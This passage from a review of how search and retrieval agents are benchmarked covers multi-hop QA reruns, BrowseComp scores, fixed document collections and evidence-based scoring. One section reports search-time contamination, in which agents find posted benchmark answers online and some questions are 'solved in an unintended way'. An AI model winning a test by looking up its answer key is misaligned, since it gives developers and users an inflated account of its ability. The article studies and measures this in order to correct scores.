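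Li and colleagues' results partly match the ranking from the first rerun. On HotpotQA, ITER-RETGEN again beat self-ask and ReAct, and ReAct again had the lowest exact match score of the methods that search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, self-ask was again slightly ahead of ITER-RETGEN on exact match. But they didn't use a judge, and the first rerun showed how misleading exact match can be for ReAct. Their version of ReAct, like the earlier one, differs from self-ask mainly in where it puts the retrieved paragraphs.

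The share of necessary paragraphs found is a useful second measure because it doesn't depend on how a model words its answer. Every method that searched repeatedly did better on this measure than a single search. But finding more of the necessary paragraphs didn't reliably lead to better answers. Self-ask found 8.6 percentage points more of them than a single search did, yet its exact match score on HotpotQA was no higher. GPT-4 Turbo could already answer 40% of the questions from memory in the expected wording, which left less for search to add.

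With GPT-3.5 Turbo, searching often lowered scores. On MuSiQue, chain of thought from memory scored 17.2, while ReAct scored 2.2, self-ask 5.6 and even Tree of Reviews only 13.2. Li and colleagues suspect that the model is much smaller than the GPT-3 version in the first rerun because its price is far lower, though price is only indirect evidence of size. Poor queries were part of the problem, since ReAct and self-ask found hardly any more of the HotpotQA paragraphs than a single search did. They can't be the whole explanation, because a single search on the unchanged question also lowered the scores. The model may have had trouble reading the passages or worded its answers in ways that exact match rejects.

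Search-R1's comparison, in which IRCoT did much worse than a single search on HotpotQA, probably has similar problems. Using the same model and retriever for every method removes two differences between them, but it doesn't ensure that each method's prompt works with that model.

### Unequal costs

A method can also score higher because it uses the model more. These are the average numbers of model calls and retrieved paragraphs per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from the two reruns:

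| Method | Model calls | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 1 | 5 |
| ITER-RETGEN, two rounds | 2 | 10 |
| ReAct | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| Self-ask | 3.2 | 15.9 |
| Tree of Reviews | 16.9 | 15.7 |

ITER-RETGEN did better than ReAct with fewer calls, so extra calls can't explain its lead. They could explain the results of Tree of Reviews, which retrieved about as many paragraphs as self-ask but called the model five times as often because it reviews paragraphs one at a time.

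Li and colleagues tested a version with the same prompt but a single line of search. With GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 43.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 51.0 for the full tree. The branches therefore help, but they may not be the best use of the extra calls. In a separate test on 100 questions, a shallower tree with 10.3 calls scored 44.3 and the standard one 51.6, which shows that much of the method's advantage depends on making more calls. A fairer comparison would be with self-ask run five times and a vote over the answers, since voting alone can raise a score.

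The number of calls is only a rough measure of the computation and time a method needs. ReAct and self-ask reprocess a growing input at every step, while the chains in a vote can share one short prompt and run at the same time. Comparisons would be more informative if they gave each method the same total number of tokens and reported the time each one takes.

### Models that no longer exist

Many of these experiments can't be repeated. Zhao and colleagues couldn't run ReAct on PaLM because Google hadn't released the model. OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-3 behind IRCoT's best scores after Trivedi and colleagues submitted their paper. By the time Li and colleagues did the second rerun, the version used for ITER-RETGEN was gone too, so they had to use old prompts with new models. They warn that prompts may not transfer well and that their own models may also disappear. They planned to release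 all their prompts and code.

Releasing the prompts and code helps, but the original model is still unavailable. Any rerun must therefore use a different model, which can itself change the result. If IRCoT and self-ask tie on GPT-4 Turbo, IRCoT's original lead may have come from the unequal setup, or the newer model may benefit less from IRCoT. Only tests on the original model could show which explanation is right.

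Open models such as Flan-T5 and Llama 2 avoid this problem because anyone can still download them and run several methods on the same questions. Publishing the result for each question would let others do the paired tests.

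## Why are current search agents hard to compare?

Developers now test search agents on questions whose answers could be anywhere on the web. A widely used set is BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues released in 2025. It has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history and politics. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that people wrote the questions to be hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. The question writers also confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent failed on them.

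A typical question describes something through several clues without naming it. If the clues are five characteristics of one person, each may fit thousands of people, so there is no obvious page to open first. But checking a suggested name against the clues is fairly quick. The agent searches the live web, and its score is the share of its answers judged correct.

### Scores in 2026

The May figures in this table come from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. The June figures come from R&D World (2026), which collected them from developers' own documents.

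| Model | BrowseComp score | Listed in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3 | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, several agents | 88.5 | June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5, one agent | 88.0 | June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 87.9 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4 | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one agent | 84.3 | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.0 | May 2026 |
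| GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | May 2026 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 77.8 | May 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7 | May 2026 |

Letting several copies of a model work together added 5.3 points for Mythos 5 and 4.2 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was 3.7 points behind Mythos 5 when both worked alone, but several copies of Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher than a single Mythos 5. A ranking that compared those last two scores without giving the number of agents would put the models in the wrong order.

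Some of the other gaps are too small to mean much. With 1,266 questions and a score of 84, the standard error is about 1 point, so Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are practically tied.

BrowseComp may also be going out of use for the most capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) lists two other tests under agentic search, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a set of expert-level questions) and DRACO. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, doesn't include BrowseComp among its current or retired tests.

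### What goes into one score

A BrowseComp score depends on at least five things: the language model, the search engine, the tool that reads web pages, the number of steps allowed, and what the program does when the record of the search gets too long. Developers usually choose all five themselves.

MiniMax's handling of long records shows how much the last of these can matter. M2 can take in about 192,000 tokens, and MiniMax deletes all replies and tool results when the record reaches 30% of that, or about 58,000 tokens. An average document in one collection built for BrowseComp questions has about 32,000 characters, or very roughly 8,000 tokens, so reading eight documents in full would trigger the deletion.

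The agent then has little more than its instructions and the question, and has to start again. It may repeat searches that have already failed, but it also drops any wrong idea it was pursuing and can go on much longer than its context would otherwise allow. The same model could get a different score with a program that summarized the record or stopped the search instead.

MiniMax reports that M2.7 gained 33.8 points on BrowseComp over the original M2. The comparison uses the M2 score of 44.0 that MiniMax had already published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If the software around the model changed in the meantime, some of the gain is due to the software.

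*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) offers a rough check because it tested several models with the same program. MiniMax-M2.5 answered 73.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, while MiniMax itself reports 76.3% for the model. A best-of-four score should normally be higher than a single-attempt score, so MiniMax's software probably suited its model better than the shared program did.

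The rivals' scores in MiniMax's table may not come from the same software as its own scores. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports using the same software for all models on agent tests unless otherwise noted. But its 84.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 matches the 83.97 that Anthropic first published, so MiniMax probably copied the figure.

Searching the live web also makes agents hard to compare, because search engines change their rankings and pages appear, change and disappear. Two agents that take the same test a few months apart search different collections, and researchers can't go back and run the second agent on the earlier collection.

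Cost also leads researchers to use different samples. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses 120 BrowseComp questions, 60 for development and 60 for testing, because running the full set was too expensive. *BrowseMaster* (2025) uses 200 random questions and its own choice of judge, and takes some competing agents' scores from those agents' papers. For a score near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 200 questions and 6.5 with 60.

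### Keeping the documents fixed

To separate the model from the search engine, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, replaced the live web with a fixed collection of documents. They built it in four steps:

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question together with its answer, and had it find web pages that supported each clue.
2. They dropped questions for which o3 supplied no usable evidence or a page would not download. This left 1,005.
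3. Fourteen students checked that the documents supported every clue, marked the supporting text and looked for further pages where something was missing. In the end, 830 questions passed.
4. To make the search harder, a model split each question into about seven simpler queries, and a program collected up to 100 Google results for each.

The collection has 100,195 documents. On average, a question has about 6 evidence documents, about 3 of which contain the answer, and 76 distracting documents. Each search returns the beginnings of five documents.

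With everything else the same, Chen and colleagues could then change only the retriever. BM25 is a standard method that matches words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a newer one that compares meanings. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14.2 |
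| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 |
| Search-R1, 32 billion weights | 3.9% | 10.4% | 6.5 |

Changing the retriever changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats GPT-4.1 and both Claude models with BM25, but falls at least 6 points behind all three with the better retriever. o3 with the better retriever also beats GPT-5 with BM25, so if two developers each published one of those scores, readers would wrongly think o3 was the stronger model.

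The fixed collection also provides good evidence that searching in several steps helps. When BM25 was given the whole question as its query, its top 100 results contained only 4.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5, using the same retriever, found 61.7% of them with an average of 23 searches, which returned at most about 116 documents. Nearly all of that difference must therefore come from better queries rather than a longer list of results.

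Chen and colleagues also gave two models all the evidence documents at once, so they didn't have to search. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%. When they had to search with the better retriever, the scores were 35.4% and 10.4%. Both models could use the evidence when they had it but failed to find most of it when searching. Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question.

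The agent's tools and reasoning effort also affect its score. Adding a tool for opening whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%. Changing the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from low to high raised its score from 13.4% to 34.6% and its searches per question from about 2 to 24. If a table gives only the model's name, a score in it could therefore be 20 points higher or lower than the same model would get with a different setup.

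### How far do the fixed-collection results carry over?

A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web, and it contains only pages gathered for these questions. To test whether this matters, Chen and colleagues added general web pages, bringing the total to 9.8 million. They call this roughly 10 times larger, but it is nearly 100 times larger. They conclude that the ranking of retrievers and agents stays the same.

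The order of the retrievers held, but the gap between them shrank. The better retriever's advantage fell from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B and from 6.5 to 3.6 for Search-R1. With BM25, Search-R1 went from 0.4 points ahead of Qwen3-32B to 0.7 behind, though gaps this small could easily be chance. Both agents are weak and rarely search more than twice, so the result may not apply to GPT-5, but the size of a retriever's advantage evidently depends on the collection.

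*CORE* (2026) tests agents on other collections. One test pairs 232 BrowseComp questions with a November 2023 snapshot of about 6.1 million English Wikipedia articles. Another uses BrowseComp-Plus questions with ClimbMix, a collection of web text that others built independently of the test. If an agent does well on all of these collections, its score is less likely to depend on how one of them was built.

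Two BrowseComp-Plus scores may not be comparable even when the agents search the same documents. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), the agent searches the files directly with command-line tools instead of a retriever. *CAFE* (2026) reports exact match and F1 instead of judged accuracy, so the 7.7 exact match score of its trained 7-billion-parameter model can't be compared with the scores in the table above.

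### Searching or remembering?

A fixed collection controls what an agent can find but not what its model learned in training. *LiveBrowseComp* tested models without any tools to measure how much they could answer from training alone. The best model, MiniMax-M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts.

This makes similar totals hard to interpret. With tools, M2.5 reached 73.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 69.8%. But the tools added only 28.5 points to M2.5's score, compared with 49.4 for DeepSeek, which had answered 20.4% from memory. Someone choosing an agent to look up things no model has learned would probably do better with DeepSeek.

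A second experiment used the BrowseComp-Plus collection with all supporting documents removed. The agents could still search, but found only irrelevant or misleading pages. Their average score fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% when they answered the same questions without tools. M2.5 dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The paper interprets this as a failure, because a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when a search turns up nothing. That argument is only partly convincing, because an agent that finds no support and declines to answer has behaved well by most users' standards, yet it gets the same zero as one that adopts a false answer from a misleading page. The drop does show that having a search tool can stop a model from giving a correct answer it could otherwise recall.

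The transcripts suggest that models draw on memory when they write queries. For every model, more than half of the queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. When a search returned supporting evidence, the model used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Some of the unused evidence may have been redundant, since a question has several supporting documents.

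*LiveBrowseComp* therefore offers 335 new questions that each depend on a fact from the 90 days before the test was built. The facts come from regularly updated records of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes, and the researchers left out well-known events. Three people tried each question with a search engine, and the researchers dropped a question as too easy if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

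Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, scores were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and a model's rank on BrowseComp didn't predict its rank on the new test. People needed about as much effort on both tests, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the drop. The protection won't last, because models trained on later text will have memorized some of these facts too.

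### Finding the answer key online

An agent on the live web can also find the benchmark questions themselves, because people post them on data-sharing sites, forums and study websites, often with the answers. Researchers call this search-time contamination, to distinguish it from ordinary contamination, in which a model has seen the answers during training.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels of search-time contamination. The search may return links to a site that hosts test questions, or the agent may open a page with the wording of the question, or one with both the question and the answer. To detect the third level, they had a language model judge the retrieved text. On one test set, with human labels as the standard, the model found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

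They ran Alibaba's open agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. The table gives the number of questions for which it came across the answer, based on their counts:

| Test set | Questions | Answer leaked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 2.7% |
| HLE, medical questions | 149 | 3 | 2.0% |
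| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 0.9% |

Leaks raise scores by less than the share of questions they affect, because the agent would have answered many of those questions correctly anyway. On MedMCQA, it got about 97.5% right when it had seen the answer and 84.4% when the search had only returned suspicious links. If the two groups of questions were equally difficult, leaks on a quarter of the questions added about 3 points. Searching raised the score by about 15 points, from 72.5% to 87.3%, so most of that gain would remain without the leaks.

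Wang and colleagues estimate that scores on HLE are inflated by up to 4%. That appears to be the difference between the score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and the score on the 77 for which no suspicious link came up (20.8%). But their program also treats links to general sites such as GitHub as suspicious, and the agent saw an actual answer for only three questions. Those three can have added at most 2 points to the overall score. The rest of the gap may come from differences in difficulty or from chance.

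Contamination also varies widely between agents. Wang and colleagues examined 100 MedQA questions and found that Google's Gemini Deep Research had opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. Tongyi DeepResearch had done so for fewer than 3 in 100. Comparing the two on MedQA would partly measure which one was more likely to come across the answers.

A search result that contains the answer doesn't prove contamination, since the purpose of searching is to find answers. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), the correct answer appeared in web search results for 25.3% of 513 sampled exam questions. The share fell to 13.8% when the results also had to contain much of the question's wording.

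These rates may not apply to BrowseComp, because exam questions circulate more widely than BrowseComp's. Anthropic corrected its published BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection program found three more questions that a single agent had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic marked all three wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

With several agents, the program found 11 such questions. This time Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. An agent with access to a leak therefore doesn't always need it, so marking every such answer wrong can be too harsh. These 11 questions are only the cases that the first program missed, so they don't show the full effect of contamination on BrowseComp.

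Blocking works only for pages that somebody has identified. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 includes the list of blocked sites for HLE, so others can at least block the same sites. Wang and colleagues also recommend closed test environments, private questions and published search records. A closed collection without copies of the test prevents leaks during the search, but it can't remove answers that a model learned in training.

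### Scoring the evidence along with the answer

BrowseComp gives full credit for a correct answer, however the agent arrived at it. An agent could confirm that an answer fits two of five clues, assume it fits the rest, and be right. It could also recall the answer and then cite a page that covers the topic but doesn't support the answer. Citations that don't support their claims are common in agents' reports.

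BrowseComp-Plus can measure some of this because people have labelled the evidence for every question. Besides the answer, Chen and colleagues score how much of the labelled evidence an agent retrieves, what share of its cited documents is labelled evidence, and how much of that evidence it cites. These are results with the better retriever:

| Model | Correct answers | Evidence retrieved | Citations that are labelled evidence | Evidence cited |
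|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 79.0% | 83.4% | 62.3% |
| o3 | 63.5% | 73.2% | 91.8% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.1% | 50.8% | 58.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 36.9% | 58.5% | 28.2% |

Ranking search agents by correct answers alone would miss differences in how well they find and cite evidence. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 tied on correct answers, but Opus 4 found and cited considerably more of the evidence. GPT-5 gave the most correct answers, but o3's citations were the most reliable.

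These measures check whether a cited document is on the list, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. A good source that the annotators missed counts against the agent. The measures are also separate averages, so they don't show how often an answer was both correct and supported.

A stricter test could use the same materials and count a question as solved only if the answer is right and the cited text supports every clue. The annotators have already marked the relevant passages. For sources outside the list, a language model could judge each sentence, as in the method of Hirsch and colleagues. Every question would then have one of four outcomes:

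| | Evidence supports the answer | Evidence does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer matches the reference** | Solved | Probably a guess, a memory or a leak |
| **Answer doesn't match** | Possible error in the reference or the sources | Failed |

The test could also repeat some questions with the supporting documents removed, as in *LiveBrowseComp*, and give credit to an agent that reports finding no evidence. Most of the extra work would be labelling. Labelling BrowseComp-Plus took over 400 hours for 1,005 questions, or about 24 minutes each. Every group that later uses the test can reuse the labels.
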